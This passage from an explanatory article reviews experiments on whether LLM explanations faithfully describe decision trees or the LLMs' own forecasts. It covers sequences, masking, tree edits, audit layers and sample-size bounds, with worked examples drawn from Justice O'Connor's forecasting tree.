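| Model | Answers correct, no sequence | Explanations correct, no sequence | Answers correct, with sequence | Explanations correct, with sequence | Answer and explanation agree, with sequence |
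|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 98.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Mistral NeMo | 45.0% | 98.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 99.5% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Zephyr SFT | 47.5% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 52.0% | 98.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 100% |

The sequence made the answers much better but the explanations worse. Answers and explanations now agreed almost perfectly, partly because they contained the same mistakes. In about a quarter of its cases, Llama 3 8B gave a wrong class and an explanation that supported it, so checking only whether the two agreed would have missed all of these errors.

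For Llama 3 8B, Cahlik and colleagues also compared each decision with the tree's. The model's explanations repeated every decision in the sequence, right or wrong, so one row of figures describes both the decisions and the explanations.

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 74.5% |

With 200 test inputs, this means one wrong decision at the first split and 51 at the seventh. A shortage of training inputs at the deeper splits cannot be the main cause, even though the seventh level can have 64 splits, which leaves about 31 of the 2,000 inputs for each on average. The explanations written without a sequence came from the same number of training inputs and were 98.5% correct. Cahlik and colleagues suspect that the sequence is less thorough than a full list of comparisons.

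To test whether the LLM used the sequence, they also randomly reversed decisions in the sequences that Llama 3 8B had written, including the final class. Almost all the changes reappeared in both the explanations and the answers. This is better evidence than agreement alone because it shows that changing the sequence changes both outputs.

However, an LLM that copies a sequence will also copy any false entry. If the entry for income is wrong, the explanation will misstate the applicant's income, even though it reports the sequence faithfully. The LLM's answer may also depend only on the last entry, the class itself. To check this, a researcher could reverse one early decision and leave the class unchanged. For the Ninth Circuit case, the sequence might be "no, no, no, yes, reverse". Changing the second entry to "yes" would put the case in a listed circuit, where O'Connor's tree stops at "affirm".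 An LLM that had learned the tree would change its answer, while one that copied the last entry would still answer "reverse" and describe a path that the tree doesn't contain.

Cahlik and colleagues' third experiment is closer to O'Connor's tree. They designed a small tree for a fictional mortgage review and ran it on real US applications. In one explanation, the mortgage is issued because the loan-to-value ratio is above 79%, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is no older than 34 and the debt-to-income ratio is no more than 40%. The corresponding sequence, "1,0,0,0,1", contains the four decisions and the outcome.

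Without a sequence, the LLMs trained on both tasks gave the right answer 81% to 86.5% of the time, and their explanations ended with the right outcome 93.5% to 99% of the time. With a sequence, both figures rose to between 97% and 100%, and the two outputs agreed in every case. A short sequence therefore seems to be enough for a small tree with familiar features. Accuracy on random trees generally fell with depth.

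An answer can be wrong even when the reasoning before it is correct. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports on small LLMs fine-tuned on correct reasoning steps and correct solutions. Llama 3.2 1B gave a wrong final answer after correct steps in up to 5.5% of samples on one dataset and 94.8% on another. With a tree, a program can detect this error by following the stated steps to their leaf.

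### Turning paths into training texts

The training examples can distort the tree. In *Through the Thicket*, an early version of the idea, Romaszewski, Sekuła and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small Google model, on paths from a random forest. For each training case, they sampled up to two of the forest's 100 trees from those that classified it correctly, and turned each tree's path for that case into text. The same case could appear twice with different reasons, so the LLM had no single path to reproduce.

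They also rescaled the measurements to whole numbers from 0 to 99, because LLMs often handle long decimals badly. In one of their examples, this turned the true statement that a petal length of 4.80 is less than 4.85 into the false statement that 64 is less than 64. An LLM that learned to write such texts perfectly would therefore sometimes make false statements.

To check the rules stated by the trained LLM, Romaszewski and colleagues found the training cases that met each rule's conditions and calculated what percentage belonged to the stated class. After they replaced symbols such as "<" with words, the average was between 77% and 92%, depending on the dataset and the number format. This measures how well a rule fits past cases, but the LLM may not have used the rule, and the rule may not appear in any of the trees.

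Yi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write much fuller training texts for their method, ReSS:

1. They train a tree with at most seven levels of splits and keep only the training cases that it classifies correctly.
2. A program extracts each case's path. GPT-4.1 receives the features, the path and the correct outcome, and writes a rationale that follows the path in order. The prompt forbids features that are not on the path and terms such as "decision tree".
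3. A program creates variants of each case by changing feature values at random within the limits set by the path. GPT-4.1 writes rationales for these too.
4. They fine-tune Qwen-2.5-3B, a small LLM from Alibaba, on all the results.

For example, the path of one 21-year-old patient in the diabetes data requires a glucose level of at most 127.5, and hers is 89. A variant of her record can have any plausible level up to 127.5. Her blood pressure is not on the path, so it can take any plausible value or become "unknown". Neither change alters the path or the outcome. In this way, Yi and colleagues turned 614 training patients into an average of 2,144 examples.

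The rationales still contain reasoning that isn't in the tree. For the diabetes data, GPT-4.1 had to explain what each condition implied about the patient's health, then list the conditions for and against the diagnosis and explain why one side outweighed the other. The 3B model therefore learned to write arguments about why some evidence outweighs the rest.

### More accurate than the tree

On all five datasets, the trained LLM was more accurate than the tree that supplied its examples. The last column is based on the fact that two models must disagree on at least as large a share of cases as the difference between their accuracies.

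| Dataset | Tree | LLM trained without variants | LLM trained with variants | Minimum disagreement between tree and LLM trained with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 78.49% | 82.26% | 82.80% | 4.3 points |
| Diabetes | 76.62% | 81.39% | 85.71% | 9.1 points |
| Credit risk | 72.40% | 76.67% | 77.67% | 5.3 points |
| Alzheimer's disease | 73.12% | 75.80% | 76.07% | 3.0 points |
| Loan default | 77.45% | 78.68% | 80.12% | 2.7 points |

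On diabetes, the LLM must have disagreed with the tree's diagnosis for at least 9% of patients, or seven in a test set of 77. The disagreement could be as high as 38% if the two were never wrong about the same patient.

Yi and colleagues removed the cases that the tree got wrong, so every outcome in the training examples matched the tree's prediction. An LLM that learned only the tree would have repeated its mistakes on new patients and scored 76.62%, the same as the tree. A method meant to preserve the tree's reasoning would have to keep the tree's wrong predictions in the training data.

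Yi and colleagues detail one case in which the trained LLM departs from the tree. The patient is 23, with a glucose level of 179, a body mass index of 44.1, a family-history score of 0.686 and a diastolic blood pressure of 90. The tree tests glucose, body mass index, family history, body mass index again and blood pressure. The patient's values are above the thresholds at all five splits, but the leaf is "non-diabetic". The LLM, which was given neither the tree nor the path, wrote out all five splits with the correct thresholds. It then stated that they all pointed toward diabetes and correctly concluded "diabetic".

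The LLM's path agreement was perfect in this case, but its label was the opposite of the tree's, so its rationale misdescribes the tree at the final step. A doctor who compared only the five conditions with the tree would find no errors and might assume that the tree had made the diagnosis.

Yi and colleagues attribute such corrections to general medical knowledge. To test this, they replaced the feature names with labels such as "Feature B" and had GPT-4.1 state each comparison without interpreting it. LLMs trained on these texts were about as accurate as the tree on every dataset. The extra accuracy therefore seems to depend on the knowledge connected with names like "glucose".

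The experiment doesn't establish whether the knowledge came from GPT-4.1 or the 3B model, because removing the feature names took away GPT-4.1's medical comments and also prevented the 3B model from using anything it already knew about glucose. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the model trained on anonymous features copied the tree, since the two could have made different mistakes. Yi and colleagues ran this comparison without the variants, which added another 4.3 points on diabetes. In a test set of 77 patients, 4.3 points is only three or four people, so the size of each contribution is uncertain.

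The quality of the tree also made surprisingly little difference. With a weaker tree that was 68% accurate on credit risk, the trained LLM still reached 76%. This helps anyone who wants good predictions from a mediocre tree, but it also suggests that the LLM's forecasts depend heavily on something other than the particular tree. A hospital that had reviewed and approved the tree would be using a different model, even though the LLM's explanations contained many of the same thresholds.

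### Are the rationales faithful to the new model?

Yi and colleagues can reply that the text should be faithful to the LLM that now makes the prediction. They checked its reasoning steps for three kinds of hallucination. On all five datasets, the LLM never cited a feature missing from the input or misstated a value. It made a false comparison, such as calling a value higher than a threshold when it was lower, in 0.22% to 1.80% of steps.

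These are good results for a 3B model, though the errors add up over several steps. At the 1.71% error rate for diabetes, about 8% of five-step rationales would contain at least one false comparison if errors were independent. The checks also compare the text only with the patient's data, so the statement "the body mass index is 44.1, which is greater than 25" would pass even if neither the tree nor the LLM used 25 as a threshold.

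Their stronger evidence comes from masking. They replaced between one and four features with "unknown" and had the LLM write a new rationale and prediction. Accuracy fell sharply when they masked features that the original rationale had mentioned, and barely changed when they masked others. An LLM trained on rationales that GPT-4.1 wrote without a tree path did much worse on this test. On the Alzheimer's data, its explanations cited 14 of the 25 features on average, and masking the cited features sometimes reduced accuracy less than masking the others. The tree's paths helped the LLM name features that mattered to its predictions.

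Masking is much less informative about thresholds. Suppose the LLM writes that glucose is above 127.5, but its prediction changes at 140, or depends on a running total of all the risk factors. Hiding the glucose level would lower its accuracy either way. Similarly, masking the circuit in the Ninth Circuit case could show that an LLM uses the circuit, but not that it treats the Second, Third, D.C. and Federal Circuits differently from the others.

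The training may also have made the masking results look better. In the variants, "unknown" appeared only for features off the path, so the LLM had learned that it could ignore those gaps and had never seen a gap on the path. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yi and colleagues found the same pattern on two datasets when they trained the LLM without variants. Still, a program could run a more convincing test by moving one value from just below a stated threshold to just above it, leaving everything else unchanged, and recording whether the LLM's prediction changes as its rationale implies.

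Experiments on arithmetic give another reason not to assume that the recited thresholds matter. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on word problems for which a program can check every step. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and their solutions contained only valid steps. On problems of that size, correct answers almost always came with valid steps. On problems with 23 operations, the models answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid steps.

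More than half of these invalid solutions had no mistakes in format or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. When two quantities both equal 21, for example, a step can use the wrong one and still get the right total. An LLM imitating a tree could similarly apply a split from the wrong branch and still reach the right leaf.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on steps from different problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, but they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, including nearly all those with four operations or fewer. On longer problems, they did little better than a program that always answers zero. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, similarly found that models trained on reasoning unrelated to the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Both studies trained small models from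 scratch, so their rates don't carry over to a fine-tuned LLM. But O'Connor's tree has at most four splits on a path, and an LLM could plausibly learn to forecast correctly for such a short tree without using the reasons it writes.

### A four-layer audit

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* describes more thorough checks, although the original model is not a single tree. This statistical model estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would change a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. A program breaks each estimate into the average effect, contributions from the student's characteristics and an unexplained remainder, and an LLM puts the result into prose. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on roughly 7,000 of these texts. The fine-tuned model receives only a student's characteristics and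 produces an estimate, a breakdown, an explanation and a recommendation.

The audit has four layers:

- **Internal consistency:** the breakdown adds up to the estimate, and every number in the prose comes from the breakdown.
- **Influence:** the features cited are the ones that influenced the original model or, in simulations, the true effect.
- **Decision:** the recommendation matches the original model's or, in simulations, the correct one.
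- **Harm:** the LLM does not recommend the course to people whom it would harm.

For real students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the internal consistency checks. The researchers include one case that shows how little passing these checks can guarantee.

| Part of the estimate | Original model | Trained LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.2289 | +0.2289 |
| Type of school | −0.0463 | −0.0463 |
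| Family's socioeconomic status | +0.0382 | +0.0383 |
| Student's expectations | +0.0306 | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics achievement | −0.0409 | not cited |
| Sex | not cited | +0.0147 |
| Mathematics achievement combined with school climate | −0.0156 | +0.0731 |
| Remainder | +0.0201 | −0.0101 |
| **Estimate** | **+0.2150** | **+0.3292** |

Both columns add up exactly, but this is a weak check because an LLM can invent any contribution and then choose a remainder that balances the sum. In the original model, the combination of mathematics achievement and school climate slightly reduced the benefit for this student, while the LLM named it as the largest reason for a greater benefit. The researchers point out that this student's estimate was unusually far off. Across all 1,834 test students, the LLM's most important feature matched the original model's 80.6% of the time.

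The third layer had a more serious problem. The LLM recommended the course to every student, including the 34 whom the original model had advised against taking it. Its recommendations still matched the original model's for 98.1% of students, because the original model had recommended the course to everyone else.

The researchers could also apply the fourth layer in simulations, where they knew the true effects. When harm was rare and the original model was imperfect, that model recommended treatment to 92.6% of the people whom treatment would harm, and the LLM recommended it to all of them. About 99.8% of the LLM's explanations were still internally consistent, the same rate as when it had learned from perfect estimates.

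Structured claims can also be correct while the prose around them is wrong. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a model so that the results of automatic checks could be read from its internal state while it wrote its reasons. On a programming task, this link with the checks reached 98.6%. Its structured claims were correct, but its fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms.

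An audit of an LLM trained on O'Connor's tree could be much stricter. The tree's splits fully determine its prediction, so a program can detect any invented reason by running the original tree on every new case and comparing its splits and leaf with those the LLM states. This would show whether the explanation matches the tree, but not whether it describes how the LLM reached its own prediction.

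### Training on the model's own reasons

An LLM can learn something about its own decisions without copying another model's explanations. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular weights for the attributes of each option. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated with the ones they had learned. The original models, without this training, reported weights almost unrelated to the learned ones (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just guessing from common sense. Further training on accurate reports brought the reported weights closer to the learned ones.

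This is more encouraging than Cahlik and colleagues' results without a shared sequence, where the answers and explanations were only weakly related. But a list of weights is simpler than a path, in which each answer determines the next question, and individual reports can contain large errors even when there is a correlation overall.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the idea directly. The researchers change parts of the input to measure which factors influence the LLM's decision, then reward explanations that mention those factors and leave out the rest. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the influence the LLM predicted and the measured influence from near zero to over 0.66.

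A developer could do something similar with an LLM trained by Yi and colleagues' method. For the 23-year-old patient, a program could vary the glucose level, find where the LLM's diagnosis changes, and use that value in a new training explanation instead of the tree's 127.5. The explanation would then describe the LLM rather than the tree. Training on it could shift the LLM's decisions, so the developer would have to measure them again.

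## Where the comparison with tests of language-model reasoning breaks

Researchers who test chains of thought can compare a text only with the LLM's hidden reasoning. When the LLM restates a decision tree, they can also compare the text with the tree, which a program can do exactly. The two comparisons can give different results. If an explanation gives the LLM's own glucose threshold instead of the tree's 127.5, it misstates the tree but may accurately report the LLM's reasoning.

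### Four combinations

Take a conservative civil rights ruling from the Second Circuit, with a private employer as respondent. Justice O'Connor's tree stops at question 2 with "affirm". Suppose four LLMs forecast this case and write one of two texts:

- **Text A:** "The ruling was conservative and came from the Second Circuit, so the tree forecasts affirmance."
- **Text B:** "The ruling was conservative, the case came from an unlisted circuit, the respondent is not the United States and the issue is civil rights, so the tree forecasts reversal."

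| What the LLM does | Text | Matches the tree? | Matches the LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions 1 and 2 and stops at "affirm" | A | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses that a conservative justice will leave a conservative ruling alone | A | Yes | No |
| Looks for the Second Circuit in a list that contains "2nd District", doesn't find it, and goes on to questions 3 and 4 | B | No | Yes |
| Guesses that the Court took the case in order to reverse it | B | No | No |

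The first two LLMs write the same correct text, so neither a reader nor a program that reruns the tree can tell them apart on this case. Their answers differ on the next case, where the same ruling comes from the Ninth Circuit. The tree forecasts "reverse", but the LLM that guesses from ideology still answers "affirm".

The third LLM works from the National Institute of Justice's wording, misapplies the tree and accurately describes the steps it took. It should get full marks on a test designed for chains of thought, because every step it states contributed to its answer. A client who wanted the tree's forecast would get the wrong one, but a developer could use the text to see that the LLM went wrong at the circuit question and trace the mistake to the word "District". The second LLM's text contains no such clue, and its correct forecast makes the problem even harder to notice.

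When code runs the tree, the text only has to match the tree, but a text meant to explain the LLM's own forecast has to match that forecast as well.

### Which existing tests carry over

As with the glucose threshold, masking can show that an LLM uses a feature but not which cutoff it applies. Kastellec's libel tree predicts "liable" when malice is above 5 and falsity is above 4.8. An LLM that used a cutoff of 7 for both would pass a masking test on a case that scores 9 on both, but its prediction would differ from the tree's on a case that scores 6 on both.

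Changing a value is more informative than hiding it, but without a tree, researchers may not know what the change should do. For medical exam questions, Matton and colleagues mainly removed facts instead of changing them. They asked, for example, whether a change from 30 to 35 in the ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, would mean anything. With a tree, this question has an exact answer, because the change can matter only if the tree has a threshold between the two values.

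Masking also creates inputs that the tree was not built for. Question 2 in O'Connor's tree has a branch for listed circuits and one for unlisted circuits, but none for a missing circuit. The developer has to choose a rule for missing circuits, and an LLM may reasonably apply a different one, such as treating an unknown circuit as unlisted. Cahlik and colleagues warn that masking may produce data unlike a model's usual inputs. For a tree, replacing the Ninth Circuit with the Second is a cleaner test than replacing it with a blank.

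Cutting the LLM's reasoning short doesn't measure faithfulness when code supplied the answer. If the prompt already contains the forecast "reverse", the LLM can repeat it no matter how much of its text the researcher removes. Standard scoring would then count the text as unfaithful, even if it restated the decision tree's path perfectly.

This test is more relevant when the LLM applies the tree, but the results are difficult to score. If steps are removed, the LLM can still use the features in the prompt to answer the missing questions without writing them out. If a false step is inserted, such as "the Ninth Circuit is on the list", an LLM that answers "affirm" is relying on its written steps, while one that corrects the mistake and answers "reverse" is following the tree. The researcher has to decide in advance which result counts as a success.

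*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests the written steps by carrying them out. A second LLM receives the steps without the original problem and tries to recover the answer, using calculators and rule-matching programs. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, GPT-4o-mini was about equally accurate with two different prompts (71.5% and 70.0%). But the steps were enough to recover 95.8% of its correct answers with the first prompt and only 45.7% with the second. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference in how complete the explanations were.

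A program can run the same kind of test on O'Connor's tree by following the stated answers to a leaf. This checks only the text, so text A would pass even if the LLM had guessed. Yang uses the correct outcome as the reference answer, but here the reference has to be the tree's leaf. Otherwise, a faithful account of the wrong forecast in *Grutter* would fail.

Planted hints, which are used to test chain-of-thought reasoning, also work well here when the LLM makes the forecast. A researcher could add to the Ninth Circuit case that a Stanford law professor expects the Court to affirm. The tree has no question about professors, so any change in the forecast departs from the tree. An LLM that changes its forecast and openly credits the professor does well in a chain-of-thought test. Here it would be honest about its own reasoning but still fail to give the tree's forecast, so the researcher needs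 to count changed forecasts as well as acknowledgments.

*AFL-Law* applies a related test to 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. It adds cues from authority, frames the case persuasively or translates it, and checks whether the LLM's verdict stays the same. Lawyers might disagree about which details are irrelevant to a verdict, but for O'Connor's tree, everything outside its four features is irrelevant by definition. When code runs the tree, a hint can't affect the forecast, but the LLM can still turn it into an invented reason when it restates the tree in prose.

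Consistency between an LLM's answer and its explanation doesn't prove that either one matches the decision tree. All four LLMs in the table are consistent, since each text ends with the forecast that the LLM gave. The LLMs that Cahlik and colleagues trained with a shared sequence also gave answers and explanations that agreed almost perfectly, including when both were wrong.

Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers to altered cases. This test is simpler with a decision tree. They describe a problem with distant comparisons. If a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, predicting its answer about a pea and a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it assigns to the bill. A tree uses only the coded features, so a program can compute the tree's answer for every altered case. Comparing the predictions with these answers shows how well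 the explanation describes the tree. To learn how well it describes the LLM, the researcher still has to give the LLM the altered cases.

### Editing the tree

No one can take an LLM's hidden reasoning, change one rule and hand it back. With a tree in the prompt, this takes a minute. The developer changes the tree, runs the new version in code and checks whether the LLM's forecasts change in the same way. Four kinds of edit expose different faults:

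- **Move a threshold.** If the libel tree's malice threshold rises from 5 to 7, a case with malice 6 and falsity 8 changes from "liable" to "not liable". An LLM that uses the right feature with its own threshold may miss the change.
- **Swap two leaves.** At question 4 of O'Connor's tree, the listed issues could lead to "affirm" and the others to "reverse". The same features still matter, so masking might not reveal an LLM that kept the old outcomes.
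- **Rename the features.** With neutral labels, as in the experiment by Yi and colleagues, every forecast should stay the same.
- **Reverse a split against common sense.** The libel tree could predict "liable" only when malice is low. An LLM that falls back on its knowledge of libel law will give the opposite answer.

Changing a feature's list of values is equivalent to moving a threshold. Suppose a developer replaces the Second Circuit with the Ninth at question 2, so the list reads Ninth, Third, D.C. and Federal. The table compares the original and edited trees with an LLM that ignores both and predicts from ideology that O'Connor will affirm conservative rulings and reverse liberal ones. The respondent is a private employer in every case.

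| Case | Original tree | Edited tree | Guess from ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative ruling, Ninth Circuit, civil rights | Reverse (question 4) | Affirm (question 2) | Affirm |
| Conservative ruling, Second Circuit, civil rights | Affirm (question 2) | Reverse (question 4) | Affirm |
| Conservative ruling, Ninth Circuit, taxation | Affirm (question 4) | Affirm (question 2) | Affirm |
| Liberal ruling, Ninth Circuit, civil rights | Reverse (question 1) | Reverse (question 1) | Reverse |

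An LLM that follows the tree changes its forecast in the first two cases. The guessing LLM never changes its forecast, yet its answers match each tree in three of the four cases. Someone who tested it only with the edited tree might take its answer to the first case as proof that it had read the new list. In the third case, both trees give the same forecast but the edited tree has a shorter path, so only an LLM's stated path can show whether it followed the edited tree.

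An LLM that has memorized the published tree is even harder to detect. This edit changes the forecast for 32 of the 624 combinations of features in the round-trip test, so an LLM that kept using the original tree would still agree with the edited tree on 94.9% of them.

### Measuring agreement before and after an edit

A developer can calculate label agreement and path agreement separately for each version of the tree, but neither measures whether the LLM responds to the edit. For that, let *T*(*x*) be the tree's forecast for case *x*, and *T′*(*x*) the edited tree's. Let *L*(*x*, *T*) be the LLM's forecast when the prompt contains tree *T*. Then

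agreement after edits = among cases in which *T*(*x*) ≠ *T′*(*x*), the share in which *L*(*x*, *T*) = *T*(*x*) and *L*(*x*, *T′*) = *T′*(*x*).

In the four cases above, the guessing LLM has a label agreement of 75% with either tree, but its agreement after edits is zero out of two. Agreement after edits requires both forecasts to be right, so an LLM gets no credit for an answer that happens to suit only one version. The developer should also report how often the LLM keeps the right forecast when the edit makes no difference. Otherwise, an LLM that reversed its answer whenever a list looked unfamiliar could score well.

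The choice of which split to edit also matters. When Mayne and colleagues tested LLMs on income prediction, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. If LLMs that apply trees behave similarly, developers should edit the splits that most affect the predictions as well as those on sensitive features.

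If code runs the tree, it can also run the edited version and give the LLM the new path to describe. The LLM's description should then include the Ninth Circuit on the list. An LLM trained on a tree's explanations has no tree in its prompt to edit. The developer would have to train a second copy on explanations from the edited tree and compare the two on the same cases. This takes more work but would show how much of the forecast comes from the tree.

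### How many cases are enough

Suppose an LLM matches the tree in every test case. If its true rate of departure is *p*, the chance of seeing no departures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* cases contain no departures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the departure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and 1% for 300. For a perfect score on the 68 cases used to compare the model and the experts in the 2002 term, it would be about 4%. A single departure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

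The cases also have to be independent and resemble those the LLM will face later. One hundred rewordings of *Grutter* would be little better than one case. Even a random sample can miss a fault confined to a small group of cases. If an LLM overrides question 3 only in tax cases, 100 random combinations have about a 23% chance of containing none of its 9 errors. Testing all 624 combinations removes this risk, although an LLM that gives different answers on different runs could still fail later.

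For agreement after edits, the relevant sample size is the number of cases whose forecast the edit changes. In a random sample of 100 combinations, replacing the Second Circuit with the Ninth would change the forecast in only about five. Even if all five pairs of answers were correct, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the exact formula. A developer should therefore select these cases deliberately or test all 32.

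### Published tests with unfamiliar rules

The published experiment closest to editing a tree uses computer programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 LLMs short programs and formal rules that defined every symbol. In one version, they exchanged the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtract and "<" meant greater than. In another, they replaced the familiar symbols with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. The table shows how often four of the LLMs predicted a program's final state correctly, and how often they wrote out every step correctly with the exchanged meanings.

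| Model | Ordinary meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols | Every step right, exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% | 0% |

QwQ 32B applied the supplied rules fairly well when the symbols were new to it, but almost never when they had a familiar meaning that conflicted with the rules. Renaming a tree's features is therefore a much easier test than reversing a split, and an LLM that passes the first may fail the second. Misreading the notation probably did not cause the failures, because most of the models matched individual rules with plain-English descriptions almost perfectly.

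Writing out the reasoning didn't help with exchanged meanings. For Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 25% to 77% with ordinary meanings, but accuracy with exchanged meanings fell from 5% to 2%.

The last column shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually made at least one mistake in the full sequence of steps, even though it almost always predicted the final state. It got every step right only 32% of the time even with ordinary meanings, so the exchanged meanings were not the cause. The typical program took about 20 steps, each with its own rules and values to write down, while O'Connor's tree requires answering at most four questions. All these models are more than a year old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98% suggests that a strong current model would follow most edits to a small tree.

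In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy (2025) tested 11 LLMs on six sets of reasoning problems. Accuracy was on average 14% lower when the premises contradicted what the models had learned. Joishy attributes this to the conflict with prior knowledge rather than a weakness in logic, and proposes asking the model to flag possible conflicts before it reasons. A developer could ask an LLM to mark any split that looks wrong and then follow it anyway. *Absurd World* (2026), a benchmark of small tasks with explicit but counterintuitive rules, cites earlier findings that models can state a rule correctly and then violate it. An LLM that did this with a decision tree would list the splits correctly but reach the wrong leaf.

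In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker test LLMs on legal questions where US states have different rules. Each prompt contains a rule that most states follow, a rule that few follow, or an invented one. They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts for each of three areas (damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements) so that changing the rule would change the outcome. An LLM that answers from memory should do best with the common rule. Doyle and Tucker conclude that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well LLMs reason about law.

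*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) revised statutes in 31 ways, such as widening an offense, removing a condition or changing a sentence, and tested five systems that predict judgments. The systems were reliable when the revision should not have changed the outcome, but struggled when it should have. A model that ignored the statute would show the same pattern. According to the paper's slides, LLMs adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence. All the systems also did better when a revision was explicit than when different wording implied it, which may mean that they matched keywords.

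*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) also separates changes that should affect a legal prediction from changes that should not, but it edits the facts of the case instead of the rule. Most legal benchmarks don't check which version of a rule a model used. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 had reference answers that cited statutes, but none of the 53 graded a model on which version of the statute it used.

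No published test seems to edit a case-prediction tree and then score an LLM's path through it. The experiments with programs and statutes are good reasons to run such a test, but they don't provide a failure rate for LLMs on O'Connor's tree.

### Are edited trees too strange?

Artificial tests can mislead when they create inputs that would never occur. Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to records of breast cancer patients, and it produced medically inconsistent records. An LLM's answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

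Editing the tree doesn't change the case, so this criticism applies only to the rules. Rules change in practice when a legislature amends a statute or an analyst refits a tree to newer data. Sherry saw no pattern in the original list of circuits, and the edited list is no odder, so the edit removes no legal logic that an LLM could have relied on.

A developer who wants a realistic alternative can use another justice's tree. Sherry reprints Justice Scalia's, which the forecasting team also derived from real votes. For a conservative civil rights ruling from the Fourth Circuit with a private employer as respondent, O'Connor's tree forecasts "reverse" and Scalia's forecasts "affirm". If the same ruling came from the Second Circuit, O'Connor's tree would forecast "affirm" and Scalia's "reverse". An LLM that expects conservative justices to affirm conservative rulings would answer "affirm" for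 both trees in both circuits, and two of its four answers would be wrong.

The objection is stronger for splits that contradict common sense. An LLM may treat a reversed split as a typing error and correct it, as a lawyer would correct "2nd District". The prompt should therefore state that the rule is intentional. Even then, a failure would show that the LLM tends not to follow odd rules, which may rarely matter with an ordinary tree.

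Passing a test with an edited tree can also be misleading. An LLM might follow an unfamiliar tree closely because it has memorized nothing that fits, but rely on memorized information when given the published tree and a famous case. So tests with edited trees can't replace tests with the original tree on cases that tree got wrong, such as *Grutter*.

### Different steps, same forecasts

An LLM could also pass all these tests without computing the tree's steps. O'Connor's tree and its reordered equivalent give the same forecast in every case, so testing forecasts cannot show which question an LLM considers first. An LLM could even check only for the two sets of conditions that lead to "affirm" and answer "reverse" otherwise. After an edit to the list of circuits, it could update those conditions and pass again.

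How the LLM reached its answer doesn't matter to a client who only wants the tree's forecast and a correct account of it, but it does matter if someone claims that the text describes that process. Edits are useful evidence for that claim because they show which splits and thresholds affect the answer, but they don't show the order in which the LLM used them.

Changing the LLM's written decisions, as Cahlik and colleagues did with their sequences, can add evidence that the answer depends on the text. Researchers can also look for the steps inside the network. They would have to identify which internal activity corresponds to "the case came from a listed circuit". The natural way to check is to change that activity and see whether the forecast changes as the tree predicts.
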